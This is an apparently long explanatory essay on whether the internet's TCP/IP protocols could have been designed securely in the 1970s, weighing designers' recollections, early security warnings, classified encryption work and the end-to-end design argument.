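# Could the Internet Have Been Built Secure from the Start?

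## What the question means and when the choices were made

The internet is many separately owned computer networks that exchange data under shared rules, or protocols. Researchers working for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), designed its two core protocols in the 1970s. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts addresses on small blocks of data, called packets, and forwards them from network to network. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) reassembles the packets into a reliable stream at the receiving end. Together, the two are called TCP/IP.

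As first built, neither protocol encrypted anything, asked senders to prove their identity, or checked that a packet came from the address written on it. Engineers have been adding such protections ever since to a system already in wide use, and the work is slow and still incomplete. People disagree about whether the designers could have done otherwise. The answer also bears on the current argument over releasing AI capability before its safeguards exist, because both sides can cite the internet as a precedent.

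### One packet, from host to host

A host is a computer attached to the network. A router, called a gateway in documents from the 1970s and 1980s, forwards packets from one network to the next. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981), which specifies the version of IP that came into wide use, traces a packet from one host to another through one router.

A program on the sending host hands its data and a destination address to the host's IP software. The software puts a header, typically 20 bytes long, in front of the data. The header holds a 32-bit source address, a 32-bit destination address, a counter that each router lowers so that undeliverable packets are eventually discarded, and a few other fields. The software wraps the packet in the local network's format and sends it to a router. The router removes the wrapping, reads the destination address, picks the next network, wraps the packet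 again and sends it on. The receiving host removes the last wrapping and passes the data to the right program, along with the source address.

The sending host fills in that source address itself, and no step in the procedure checks it. Sending packets with a false source address is called spoofing. The router also holds the whole packet in readable form, so whoever controls the router can copy it.

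The receiver might not notice a change either. IP carries a 16-bit checksum, but it covers only the header, and every router recomputes it because the counter has changed. TCP has a separate checksum that covers the data. Researchers developed the internet protocols on the ARPANET, a packet network that ARPA had funded since 1969. It added a 24-bit checksum to each packet on each telephone circuit, according to *A History of the ARPANET* (1981) by Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm that built the switches. These checksums protect against noise on the line, but none of them uses a secret, so a person who alters a packet can compute a new checksum to match.

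The original Internet also delivered packets whether or not the receiver wanted them. Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues (2005), in *Off by Default!*, describe its architecture as one in which any host can send any amount of traffic to any other, apart from the limits of congestion control. They proposed a network whose routers forward a packet from A to B only if B has declared that it will accept traffic from A. Their paper is a feasibility sketch for the routers of 2005, so it is weak evidence about 1975, but it shows that open reachability was a default and that a network could have a different one.

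The 1981 header does have an optional field for "security". It holds labels for a packet's classification level (from Unclassified to Top Secret), its compartment, and its handling restrictions in Defense Intelligence Agency codes, plus a code for separating the traffic of closed groups. A packet marked Top Secret travels in the same readable form as any other, and an eavesdropper can use the label to pick out sensitive packets.

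An attacker who spoofs a source address never sees the reply, which goes to the address's real owner, but Robert Morris found a way to attack a server without seeing it. Bellovin's *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, a 1989 paper that he reprinted with comments in 2004, describes the method. TCP opens a connection with three messages. The client sends a starting number, the server acknowledges it and sends its own, and the client must acknowledge the server's number before data can flow. Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system raised its starting number by a constant amount every second and by half that amount for every new connection. An attacker could therefore open one ordinary connection, note the server's number, calculate the next one, and complete a second exchange in the name of a host that the server trusted. The trusted host would reject a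 reply it had not asked for, so the attacker waited until it was down, or jammed it. The server would then run the attacker's commands, because Berkeley's remote-login tools accepted a source address as proof of identity.

Bellovin conceded in his later comments that no official standard had ever approved that use of addresses, and that TCP had never guaranteed unpredictable sequence numbers. The vulnerability arose because one layer of software relied on a guarantee that the layer below did not provide.

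### Six meanings of "secure"

People who call the internet insecure may have any of several failures in mind.

| Meaning | The guarantee | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only the intended receiver can read the data | Encryption |
| Integrity | The receiver can detect any change to the data | A check value that depends on a secret key |
| Authentication | A host or person really has the identity it claims | Keys, and a trusted way to tie keys to names |
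| Truthful source addresses | A packet came from where its header claims | A check at the point where the packet enters the network |
| Availability | The service keeps running under attack | Spare capacity, and a way to refuse or ration traffic |
| Safe hosts | An intruder cannot take over the computers themselves | Sound software and careful administration |

Cryptography is the main tool for the first three rows but helps little with the others. Encrypting packets doesn't prevent a flood of them, and ensuring that source addresses are truthful doesn't require encryption.

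Ballani and colleagues separate attacks that take over a machine from attacks that leave it intact but too busy to serve anyone. One or two packets can be enough to take over a machine, so a network defence has to stop them before they arrive, whereas a defence against overload can start after the attack does. They also note that the first line of defence against takeover is a secure operating system, which is outside the scope of network protocols.

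Authentication provides less security than the word suggests. By 2004, several proposals aimed to cut spam by authenticating the source of email, but Bellovin expected them to fail. Proving a sender's identity does not show that the sender has permission to write to you, and most people accept mail from anyone. A spammer can register a domain and send authenticated email from it. The first phishing message Bellovin knew of really did come from the domain it claimed, paypa1.com, which has the digit one in place of the final letter of "paypal". Routers have a similar problem when they exchange information about which networks they can reach. A router can authenticate its neighbour, but the neighbour may be passing on false information from a machine further away.

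The question in the title therefore has several answers, which may differ. Even if encrypting all traffic was out of reach in 1975, ensuring truthful source addresses might not have been. And perfect encryption between two hosts would not have helped if an intruder already controlled one of them.

### Ciphers, keys and where the encryption happens

A shared-key cipher uses the same secret number, called the key, to scramble and unscramble data. In 1977 the US government published one for general use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key.

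Shared keys can prove identity as well as hide data. Bellovin describes a login scheme in which a host and a small device in the user's possession hold the same key. The host sends a random number, both sides encrypt it, and the user sends back the result. An eavesdropper who records the reply cannot reuse it, because the next random number will be different. But the scheme protects only the login. Everything typed afterwards crosses the network unencrypted, and an attacker who knows the session's sequence numbers can take it over.

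Shared keys are difficult to manage because both ends must have the key before they start. If every pair of hosts needs its own key, *n* hosts need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. In *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, Postel (1981) guessed that the ARPANET would have about 250 hosts at the start of 1983, which would require 31,125 keys. A key distribution centre, a trusted server that shares one key with each host and issues temporary keys for each conversation, reduces the number of long-term keys to 250, but every user has to trust the centre and rely on it being available.

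Public-key cryptography, which researchers outside government began to publish in 1976, removes the need for a secret shared in advance. Each party has two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A stranger still has to know that a public key belongs to the party named as its owner. A certificate is a signed statement that it does, and the signer must be someone the stranger has reason to believe.

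Designers also had to choose where to encrypt. Link encryption puts a device at each end of a line. In the journey described above, the router would decrypt the packet, read the address, and encrypt the packet again for the next line. A wiretapper on the telephone circuits that the ARPANET leased, mostly from AT&T, could read neither the header nor the data, but anyone with access to the inside of the router could read both. With end-to-end encryption, the sending host encrypts the data and only the receiving host decrypts it. The header has to stay readable because the routers need the destination, so an observer can still see who is communicating with whom, and how much. Military users had devices for both kinds of encryption by the end of the 1970s.

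The two methods also require decisions from different people. A network operator can install link encryption without asking anyone, but end-to-end encryption requires a change at every host, and the hosts belonged to many separate organisations.

### Three periods of choice

The first period, from 1973 to 1978, was the design period. The ARPANET already existed. According to Bolt Beranek and Newman, its objectives were to learn how to interconnect computers and to make research more productive by sharing them. Ideally, a user anywhere could run any program on any connected machine without modifying the program. By 1973 ARPA also had radio and satellite networks to connect. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues (1997) write in *A Brief History of the Internet*, the designers' own account, that Robert Kahn of ARPA asked Vint Cerf, then at Stanford, to work out a protocol with him that spring. Kahn had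 already set some ground rules. No network would have to change internally to join, routers would keep no record of the flows passing through them, and nobody would control operations globally.

Cerf and Kahn circulated a first version in September 1973 and published a refined one in 1974. It described a single protocol, TCP. Experiments with voice then showed that some programs worked better if they handled lost packets themselves instead of having TCP correct them, so the designers split off IP as a separate, simpler layer. The address format allowed for only 256 networks, which seemed ample. At this stage, changing the protocol meant rewriting a handful of experimental programs. David Clark, one of the group, later ranked the architecture's goals in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). His list omits security and ranks survivability first and accountability last.

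The specification of TCP/IP and the switch to it took from 1978 to 1 January 1983. The Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, and the IP specification quoted above followed in September 1981. Two months later Postel published the plan for moving the ARPANET off its older host protocol, NCP. Each organisation had to begin converting its hosts by January 1982 and finish within the year. Postel estimated the number of hosts at 200, rising to 250, and warned that these figures were speculative.

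Not everyone hurried to switch to TCP/IP. When someone claimed that there was no technical way to force the change, Postel replied, in a message reproduced in Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol*, that a simple modification to the program in the network's switches would do it. According to Living Internet, the team disabled NCP for a full day in mid-1982, so that only sites with TCP/IP could communicate, and for two more days that autumn. The switchover took place on the appointed date, and the designers recalled that it went "surprisingly smoothly". So at least once, a small group backed by the Defense Department changed the protocol on essentially every host of the internet's main network by a deadline. In October 1983, according to Telepolis' *Celebrating the Birthday of the Internet*, the ARPANET split in two. Operational military users moved to their own network, MILNET, and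 the researchers kept the old name.

The Internet grew into commercial use between 1983 and 1995. The National Science Foundation required TCP/IP on its university network, NSFNET, in 1985, and universities that took its money for a connection had to open that connection to all qualified users on campus. Dozens of manufacturers added TCP/IP to their products. The foundation spent $200 million on the programme between 1986 and 1995, which gave it some influence over what people built. But by April 1995, when it stopped funding the backbone, there were more than 50,000 networks by Leiner and colleagues' count, and private companies carried the long-distance traffic. By then, no one could switch off the old protocol for a day. Bellovin writes that protocol-level problems are very hard to fix if the fix has to remain compatible with equipment already in use.

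### When a choice counts as available

In hindsight, almost any protection looks as if it had been available, so the question needs a test. A different choice counts as available in a given period only if it meets three conditions. First, the designers could use the necessary knowledge, so a method known only inside an intelligence agency fails even if it worked. Second, the equipment was affordable and the method didn't take too much processor time. Third, someone had the authority to choose it for the network, not just recommend it.

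Public-key cryptography in 1974 fails the test because nobody had published it, and compulsory encryption on every host in 1995 fails because nobody could have required it. A proposal in Bellovin's 1989 paper seems to pass. He suggested generating TCP's starting sequence numbers with DES so that an attacker could not predict them. The cipher was public, and he cited a software encryption time of 2.3 milliseconds on a slow computer, a delay that occurs only once per connection. Berkeley's programmers could have included it in their next release. It would have blocked one method of spoofing, but it would not have encrypted the data.

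Whether a choice passes this test is separate from whether it was a good idea or would have produced a network that anyone wanted to join. The harder problem is that some conditions weakened as others improved. Authority over the protocols was greatest when they ran on a few research machines and declined as the network spread, while public cryptography and cheap computing arrived over the same years. If all the conditions ever held for something as ambitious as encrypting most traffic, it was most likely for a short time before the 1983 switchover.

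## The case that security had to wait

Several of the people who built the network do not think they missed a chance in those years. Their reasons are scattered over many interviews, and none of them seems to have set the reasons out as a single argument. Almost all the testimony dates from 2014 or later, more than thirty years after the 1983 switchover. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

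1. The network was an experiment, and its users were a small group who knew one another or could easily find one another.
2. Nobody knew whether it would work. Getting it to run came first, and every extra requirement put that at risk.
3. The cryptography best suited to a network of strangers became public only in 1976, when the design of TCP/IP was well advanced.
4. Security would have made the network harder to use, and a harder network would have won fewer users.
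5. Engineers could add protection later, once the network had proved itself.

The fifth premise matters most. The other four are reasons to put security off, which does little harm if engineers can add it later with reasonable effort. If they can't, those four reasons explain the omission but don't justify it.

### Known users

Vint Cerf told eWeek, in *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* (2014), that the network long belonged to scientists and the military. Commercial services arrived around 1989, and the general public followed with the web. Steve Crocker, who worked on the original ARPANET team, told SC Magazine (2019) that so few people were involved in the 1960s and 1970s that it wasn't hard to track down anyone who wanted to abuse the system.

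Alex McKenzie worked on the ARPANET at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN). In Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, he said that nobody at BBN in 1969 expected a worldwide commercial network. "We were building the prototype," he said, and surely a later network would "learn from our mistakes and do things differently." He added that they might have thought about people who wanted to break things, but mostly they worked with friendly people.

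The designers knew that this protection was social, not technical. Dan Lynch, who ran the computing facilities at the research institute SRI, told SC Magazine about a colonel in the late 1970s who was keen for the military to use email. Lynch dissuaded him by showing him how easy email was to forge. So the first premise describes a risk that people knowingly accepted, at least by then. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that the usual story of trusted users is "not wrong, but it's incomplete", because the Defense Department was developing an encrypted network for its own use at the same time.

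McKenzie's recollection also fits 1969 much better than 1978. In a March 1988 interview, published as Pelkey's *Interview of Dave Clark* (2010), David Clark described ARPA's working meetings of the mid-1970s as an effort to plan the successor to the ARPANET protocols. The designers of that successor, TCP/IP, had the prototype to learn from and funding from the same agency, and they left security out again.

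### Making it work first

Cerf gave his fullest account of the second premise to Business Insider in January 2019. He had spent five years on the network and wanted to see whether it would work. He still had to get the protocols onto several operating systems and set a deadline for the switch. Stopping to build in public-key cryptography "would not have aided my sense of urgency," he said, so they didn't do it. The South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws* carries the same remarks.

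Crocker was blunter, telling SC Magazine, "There's no question we traded speed-to-market for security." He thinks the opposite choice would have slowed the internet's growth in the 1990s. These recollections came long after the events, but Clark's 1988 ranking of the design goals, which omits security, is consistent with them.

Cerf's other regret helps show how the designers judged proposals at the time. He gave the internet 32-bit addresses, enough for 4.3 billion devices, more than the number of people then alive. He now wishes he had chosen 128 bits. But in the interview carried by the South China Morning Post, he said it would have been laughable to ask for that many addresses to run an experiment. A demand for security against criminals worldwide might have sounded about as laughable.

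The most quoted statement of this premise is a comparison with the Wright brothers, but its source, Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a journalist's history of cyber war, is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote a paper warning about the risks of shared networks. According to Kaplan, ARPA's deputy director, Stephen Lukasik, took the paper to Larry Roberts, the chief scientist of the ARPANET project. Roberts was annoyed and pleaded not to have a security requirement imposed on the project. He said it would be like expecting the Wright brothers to carry twenty passengers fifty miles on their first flight. He wanted to proceed step by step, and said the Russians would need decades to build anything similar.

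The book puts none of this in quotation marks. Kaplan explained where he got it in two interviews, one with Knowledge at Wharton and one for The Long + Short's *Going dark* (2016). He had asked the man who ran ARPA, evidently Lukasik, what he made of Ware's paper. In both interviews Kaplan attributes the plea to "the team" and does not name Roberts. The wording is therefore Kaplan's retelling of what Lukasik remembered somebody else saying more than four decades earlier. Kaplan also told both interviewers that Ware's paper was secret, whereas in the book Ware delivers it at a computer conference in New York. The story is decent evidence of the team's attitude, but not of Roberts's exact words.

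Roberts may also have cared more about security than the story implies. In Feldman's *Turing with Vint and Whit* (2023), a conversation between Cerf and Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, Diffie says that Roberts went to the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1972 to ask it to think about security for the ARPANET. They fell out because Roberts's office did not want to fund classified research. Roberts then spent the next week raising network security with the researchers he funded. One of them was John McCarthy, Diffie's boss at Stanford, which is how Diffie came to work seriously on cryptography. This testimony is also second-hand, and it concerns events half a century earlier. But the two stories are compatible, because Roberts could well have refused a security requirement before the network existed and then looked for help once it was running, which is what "step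 by step" would mean.

### The timing of public-key cryptography

"It wasn't that we ignored security, we thought about it a lot," Clark told SC Magazine. This is believable because his doctoral research, finished in 1973, was about secure systems. He was trying to shrink the core of Multics, an operating system used at MIT, until it was small enough to verify. He says security was left out because some of the technology, such as public-key encryption, did not exist yet. Encryption came in separate, expensive boxes, and because the cipher was built into the hardware, everyone had to agree on the same one.

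Clark is right about the first few years. Cerf and Kahn circulated their first design in 1973. Diffie and Martin Hellman did not publish the idea of public-key cryptography until 1976, and RSA, one of the first working systems, followed in 1977. Clark's case is weaker for the years after that first period. Cerf told Feldman that the 1976 paper appeared while the designers were still going through versions of TCP/IP, and that its importance for security was very clear. The Defense Department did not adopt TCP/IP as a standard until 1980. So from 1976 the idea was no longer unknown, though a defender could fairly reply that it was unwise to base a new network on a method only one or two years old.

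Cerf's own reason for waiting was the work of managing keys. He had already worked with the NSA on encrypting packets with shared keys, and he remembers their physical delivery as a nightmare. Public-key methods removed the need for a courier, but somebody still had to manage the keys at each site. Graduate students were doing most of the work on the internet, and they get distracted by exams and theses, so he recalls thinking, "Why don't we wait."

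### Fewer users

The fourth premise also concerns students, this time as users. Cerf told his 2019 interviewer that most early users were college students who would not have been disciplined about their keys, and many could have been locked out. "We might not have been able to get much traction," he said. This is a guess about something nobody tried, and Cerf says he doesn't know whether a system for distributing keys would have worked. The record of competing networks is a better test of the premise than people's memories.

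Some support comes from much nearer the time, in the 1988 interview with Pelkey, where Clark described how hard it had been to move people to TCP/IP. They were comfortable with what they had, and agreed to change as long as it didn't have to be this year. He received hate mail about TCP. One critic complained that the specification weighed twelve pounds, took six years to read and implement, and ran like molasses. Another complaint was that TCP would never fit on a small computer, so Clark wrote a version in about 1,000 instructions to prove the critic wrong. Even at the design stage, his MIT colleague David Reed had thought the first TCP proposal much too complicated and drafted an alternative. If people found the protocol too heavy without security, adding key management would hardly have made them more willing to adopt it. I think this is the best evidence for the fourth premise.

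However, the ARPANET's sites had no choice about switching to TCP/IP in 1983. Clark said that the switch had to be legislated, and people grumbled and complied. A harder protocol could have put off the universities and companies that joined later, but it could not have driven away the first users in the same way. The designers also added a large job to the transition when they thought it was worth it. They separated email from the file-transfer protocol and redesigned it, which Clark remembered as the one serious upheaval for application programs. According to Lynch, the redesigned email was as easy to forge as before.

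Diffie goes further than Cerf. He told Feldman it was "incredibly lucky" that the designers lacked the machinery for a secure network, because such a network would have become a national command and control system. Its operators could have kept people out, and startups would have been among those excluded. On this view, early security would have been a mistake even if it had required no extra money or effort. But the argument depends on which kind of security the designers would have chosen. Control over who may connect gives the operator the power to exclude people, whereas encryption between two hosts need not.

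### Adding it later

Cerf said in a 2019 interview that security "is retrofittable into the internet." His examples were HTTPS, which uses public-key cryptography to protect web pages, and login systems that ask for a random code as well as a password. He thought security had been easier to add than address space. Work on longer addresses began in the mid-1990s, and by the time of the interview only a little more than a quarter of Google's users had one.

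Cerf's examples do not depend on network operators. A website and a browser can adopt HTTPS by themselves, and a bank can introduce login codes on its own. But network operators have to install the check for truthful source addresses, and HTTPS does not stop floods of traffic. Cerf's claim is therefore sound for confidentiality and some kinds of authentication, but much less so for the other meanings of "secure".

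It also matters when he came to believe this. In the 2019 interview he describes retrofitting as something that turned out to be possible, but in the 2023 conversation he says he waited "because it was clear we could retrofit that into the architecture". Only the second version can justify the decision, and he gave it 47 years after the paper that prompted the decision, when he already knew how things had turned out.

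### Impossible, or unwise at the time

These recollections support two claims. The stronger is that a secure internet was impossible. Clark comes nearest to it when he cites missing inventions and expensive boxes, but he is talking only about encryption. The weaker claim is that security was possible, at least in part, but unwise. Crocker implies this with the word "traded", and so does the plea that Kaplan attributes to Roberts. Cerf says explicitly that, even with hindsight, he does not think building security in at the launch would have been a good idea.

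Clark may offer the best argument for the weaker claim, though he presents it as a criticism of his own group. According to SC Magazine, he told an audience at Google that almost the only people the designers could consult about security came from the NSA. Those advisers focused on confidentiality between two parties who trust each other. Most internet traffic turned out to be between parties who are willing to communicate but unsure whether to trust each other, and Clark says the designers "totally screwed up availability". A network secured in 1978 might have been very good at stopping wiretappers but had no defense against fraud or floods of traffic.

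Anyone who holds the weaker claim must accept that the designers had a choice, and Cerf's "And so we didn't" describes one. Sjouwerman (2019), in *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, objected that this account leaves out resistance from the NSA. Sjouwerman's company sells security training, so he has an interest in the subject, but his objection matters. If the NSA stood in the way, the designers were less free to choose than Cerf's 2019 explanation suggests, for reasons unrelated to urgency or students.

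## The case that security was within reach

Sjouwerman assumes that there was some workable encryption for the NSA to resist. One case against the designers, here called the secrecy argument, starts from the same assumption. According to this argument, full protection for packet networks was technically possible in the 1970s, and people working for defence and intelligence agencies had built it, but official secrecy kept it from everyone else. The argument doesn't depend on whether the NSA also blocked encryption on purpose.

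Another argument is that a few easy fixes would have blocked whole classes of attack, without secret technology or encryption of the whole network. These fixes include requiring a login at every dial-in point, using unpredictable starting numbers in TCP, and checking source addresses. The argument has no well-known advocate, and its best early support is a one-page memo about break-ins.

A reader can accept either argument and reject the other. Someone who thinks the encryption of the 1970s was too slow, too secret or too awkward can still fault the designers for leaving out a source-address check, while someone who thinks encryption was ready can dismiss the simple fixes as patches that would have left every packet readable. The blame also falls on different people. Under the secrecy argument, it falls mostly on governments, and researchers are largely excused because they could not use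 what they were not allowed to see. Under the simple-fixes argument, it falls on those researchers and on the sites that ran the hosts.

US rules kept radio amateurs from encrypting their data, so Karn's 1987 paper *Another Look at Authentication* proposed leaving packets readable and adding a checksum computed with DES. The checksum would expose forged or altered packets.

### What people knew before TCP/IP

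In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a packet network for the US Air Force that could survive a nuclear attack. He described it in a series of eleven reports, *On Distributed Communications*, one of which covered secrecy. In that report, Baran (1964) questioned the military habit of trusting everyone with a clearance and suspecting everyone without one. He expected spies among the cleared people too, and he aimed to make stealing information too expensive to be worthwhile.

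Baran's method was to encrypt twice. The sender would encrypt a message's contents so that only the recipient could decrypt them, and a weaker, cheaper cipher would hide the addressing information on each hop, as Jillian Foley explains in *Edges and Ends* (2022), an article in the newsletter Keyed In. The network would encrypt trivial messages along with important ones, so that a spy could not tell which were worth attacking. The "security" label in the 1981 IP header instead made the important ones easier to identify. The volume's table of contents, which Young posted to a cryptography mailing list in *Baran on Net Security* (1996), also lists the generation and distribution of keys. RAND urged the Air Force to build the network in August 1965, and its *Recommendation to the Air Staff* (1965) made cryptography an integral part of the switching, but nobody built the network.

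Willis Ware's *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), which supposedly provoked the remark about the Wright brothers, dealt with a different kind of system. It described a central computer that many people used at once from distant terminals, through a switching centre. Ware listed the places where information could leak. Someone could tap the lines, pick up radio emissions from the equipment or attach a recorder to a terminal. The switching centre could connect the wrong user, and a maintenance engineer could quietly rewire the machine. Ware also predicted that computer networks would "inevitably go international", and that a foreign government might someday set its professionals to work on them. The warning was not secret, because he wrote it for a computer conference in Atlantic City (Kaplan's book names the wrong city).

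Ware also questioned whether a network can rely on friendly users. People who handle classified data work under a single authority that trains and can punish them. Users from many companies or agencies have no such authority over them, so Ware concluded that designers might not be able to count on their goodwill. Cerf, Crocker and McKenzie later offered nearly the opposite premise for the ARPANET.

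Ware's proposals were less detailed than his warnings. He thought reusable passwords might be unwise, because an eavesdropper could capture one, and he cited a suggestion that classified systems needed passwords that worked only once. On encryption he mostly asked questions, such as whether the telephone companies should develop the equipment, and whether the central computer could encode data before sending it if each terminal had a decoder. He noted that satisfactory equipment was generally not available outside government. For detailed countermeasures, RAND's summary of Ware's paper refers readers to a companion paper, Petersen and Turn's *System Implications of Information Privacy* (1967). It recommended once-only passwords, shielding against radio emissions, and systematic checks on hardware, software and staff. Petersen and Turn thought engineers could build systems in which the cost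 of protection was proportional to the amount a customer wanted.

By the end of 1973 the ARPANET had intruders. Bob Metcalfe, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, reported them in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973), number 602 of the Requests for Comments (RFCs), the network's series of working notes. He gave three reasons why the network was vulnerable. Many people chose passwords that were easy to guess, such as their first name or ZXCVBNM. Users could dial in from a terminal without identifying themselves, and the phone numbers circulated freely. Some people still enjoyed breaking into systems, even though everyone knew it was easy. In the preceding weeks someone had crashed at least two major hosts under suspicious circumstances, and two high-school students in Los Angeles had compromised the administrator's password on a third.

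Crocker remembered that it wasn't hard to track down anyone who abused the network. Metcalfe complained at the time that dial-in users, some of whom used to cheat the telephone company, got access "in a most anonymous way". Metcalfe's account deserves more weight because he wrote it at the time, while Crocker was relying on memory. Metcalfe was writing three months after Cerf and Kahn circulated their first design, so the network's users were already more than a small circle of colleagues when work on TCP began.

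Metcalfe proposed no specific fixes and only advised sites not to sit and hope. But the remedies were obvious from his complaints: better passwords and a login at the dial-in machines. Neither required cryptography, so the memo strongly supports the argument that easy fixes were available. That support is limited, though, because both remedies protect the hosts and would have left TCP/IP unchanged.

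### The people who say they built it

Karl Auerbach says he was working on secure networks while the internet's designers were leaving security out. In a 2022 message signed "karl" to a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, he wrote that he had spent the 1970s working for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and then for intelligence agencies. By the late 1970s, he said, his group had invented much that others later had to re-invent, including key management, virtual networks and IPsec, the standard for encrypting IP packets that first appeared in 1995. He said the group had most of it running in production but could publish none of it, because the Cold War was "running very hot" and the agencies were extremely worried about national security.

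Auerbach gave more details three years later in *The invention of what we now call NAT* (2025). His group did the work in the mid-1970s at System Development Corporation (SDC), a contractor in Santa Monica, on a project that was then classified. His colleagues included Dave Kaufman and Frank Heinrich, and their managers were Gerry Cole and Clark Weissman. The group had concluded that a layer for individual packets should sit underneath TCP, and it put its security system there. Packets then travelled over an existing TCP network through encrypted tunnels, each with its own security level. If Auerbach remembers this correctly, the group added encryption without rebuilding the network that carried the traffic.

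This testimony describes events nearly fifty years earlier, and the two accounts differ. In the 2022 account, the group got its inventions "working in production environments". In the 2025 account, the system worked, and Auerbach "heard" that someone had put it into worldwide production, which makes the wide deployment hearsay. Neither he nor Kaufman is sure how much they may say even now, so outsiders cannot check how many machines used the system, how fast it ran, or how the machines got their keys. Modern terms such as IPsec may also make the old work sound more like its successors than it was.

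A document from the time supports part of the story. In December 1975 Kaufman and Auerbach (1975), in *A Secure, National System for Electronic Funds Transfer*, an SDC working paper, described a payment network for banks and shops. Each bank's computer would connect to the network through a box called a Network Cryptographic Device, which held a different key for every other box. A message would cross the network as follows:

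1. The sending side computes an error-detection code and attaches it to the message.
2. The sender's box encrypts the message and the code together, using the cipher that became DES, which the government had published as a proposal that March.
3. The receiver's box decrypts them with the key that it shares with that one sender.
4. The receiving side recomputes the code. A mismatch exposes tampering, and a match shows that the message came from the only other holder of the key.

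The scheme therefore provided confidentiality, integrity and authentication. To send a message to a bank in another region, a gateway would wrap it inside a second message addressed to a gateway in that region. Long-distance traffic could cross a commercial public network, because the boxes would protect it. Kaufman and Auerbach cited Cerf and Kahn's 1974 paper, so they knew the published design that became TCP/IP.

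The paper shows that the right people had the right ideas at the right time, but not that they built the classified system. *The System Builders*, SDC's official history (Baum, 1981), does list Network Cryptographic Device as an SDC trademark. Foley also describes a comparable arrangement on the ARPANET itself. Early in the network's life, the Defense Communications Agency experimented with Private Line Interfaces, which encrypted sensitive messages before they crossed the civilian network. The messages were exposed only between the device and the host.

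But other SDC documents count against Auerbach's claim that the group could publish nothing. *Design Alternatives for Computer Network Security* (Cole, 1978), written by his manager, set out the options, and the National Bureau of Standards published it openly. His colleague Heinrich wrote the companion volume, *The Network Security Center*. The classified system may well have stayed secret while the general ideas circulated.

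That is a problem for the secrecy argument. Designers of a public network could not use the methods SDC kept secret, and nobody was withholding the ones it published. Cerf complicates this division, because he had worked with the NSA on encrypting packets and so knew something of such work firsthand. There is also written evidence that officials restricted some security advice. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, the report of a Defense Department task force, Ware explained that its Confidential marking was a "prudent step to control dissemination", because readers would tend to treat the report as official policy. Foley, however, attributes the lack of encryption in the ARPANET to the civilians who built it. She writes that the military funders promoted Baran's design, but the researchers left out encryption because it mattered little to them and added complexity.

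A recollection from MITRE, a research organisation that serves the Defense Department, suggests that government customers had not solved the whole problem either. Ricker (2026), in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, an online discussion among internet veterans, says the intelligence agencies were very interested in secure networks, "if we could make it all work". One camp trusted cryptography and another trusted verified operating systems, but his colleagues concluded that neither was enough alone. They were trying to keep several levels of classified data apart on shared machines, which is harder than encrypting traffic between two hosts. His account is so far compatible with Auerbach's, but it suggests that "full protection" overstates what anyone had.

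### A warning is not a design

The designers' best reply to these warnings is that an engineer can know about a threat without knowing how to defend against it. An engineer who hears that someone may tap the line still doesn't know which cipher to use, where to put it, where the keys will come from, or what to do when a user loses one.

Metcalfe's memo and Ware's paper contain no network design, and Petersen and Turn offered a list of countermeasures for shared computers. Baran got further, deciding what to encrypt and where, and considering the keys. But in the foreword to the series, he placed the secrecy volume among those that describe the system "in general terms" rather than those that give "nuts-and-bolts detail". He was also designing for a single military owner, and Foley argues that central control of keys suited the armed forces but could not work in a decentralised network.

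Kaufman and Auerbach came closest to a design that someone could have built. They specified the cipher, the position of each box and the path of each message. They admitted that their network boxes were "quite unlike anything now produced", but said the technology to make them existed. They assumed the boxes would change their keys automatically, but did not explain how. Their gateways had to read each message in order to forward it, so every gateway needed a secure building, which is reasonable for banks but much less so for a network that any university could join.

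The same paper contains an early challenge to Cerf's belief in retrofitting. Kaufman and Auerbach wrote that linking dissimilar local systems securely after the fact "may be virtually impossible". They were thinking of banks with incompatible messages and different ways of handling customers' PINs. Adding HTTPS to a network on which everyone already used TCP/IP was easier, so its later success doesn't prove them wrong.

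The designers' reply is a weak answer to the argument that easy fixes were available. "Ask for a password before giving access" is already a design, or close to one. The network lacked someone to insist on it. In the same online discussion, Denny (2026) quotes an exchange in which Brian Carpenter, who worked at the physics laboratory CERN, recalled that security sections became normal in RFCs only around 1989, and that most of them were very weak for years afterwards. Even security specialists could not always get simple precautions adopted. Ricker says that MITRE's two computer security departments kept pressing their own IT staff to tighten up the few hosts with dial-in modems, and got no response. Then, over one weekend, the staff introduced a set of new measures without explanation. The specialists later found out that intruders had been dialling in through those modems and using MITRE's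 network to reach other sites.

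## Whether security belongs in the network or in the computers it connects

The designers' defenders and critics both treat the missing protection as a loss, but disagree about whether anyone could have avoided it. A third view is that most of it was no loss, because a network is the wrong place for most security, and so a network that merely forwards packets was sound design. Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out this reasoning in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). They had presented an earlier version at a conference in April 1981, and Clark and Reed had both taken part in the early arguments over TCP.

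The end-to-end argument concerns functions that need the knowledge and help of the program at each end of a connection. The network can't perform such a function completely, so designers should leave it to the endpoints. The network may still offer a partial version, but only to improve performance.

### The file-transfer example

Suppose a program has to copy a file from a disk on computer A to a disk on computer B. A's program reads the file, A's communication software splits it into packets, the network carries them, and B's software reassembles them for a program that writes the file to B's disk. Saltzer and colleagues list five things that can go wrong. The disk may return bad data, the software may copy data incorrectly, a processor or memory may fail momentarily, the network may lose, alter or duplicate packets, and either computer may crash partway through.

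Engineers could try to strengthen every step, or they could store a checksum with the file. After the transfer, B reads its new copy back from the disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the result matches the stored checksum, the transfer is complete. Otherwise, A starts again. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the five dangers, so the program would still need the final check for the other four.

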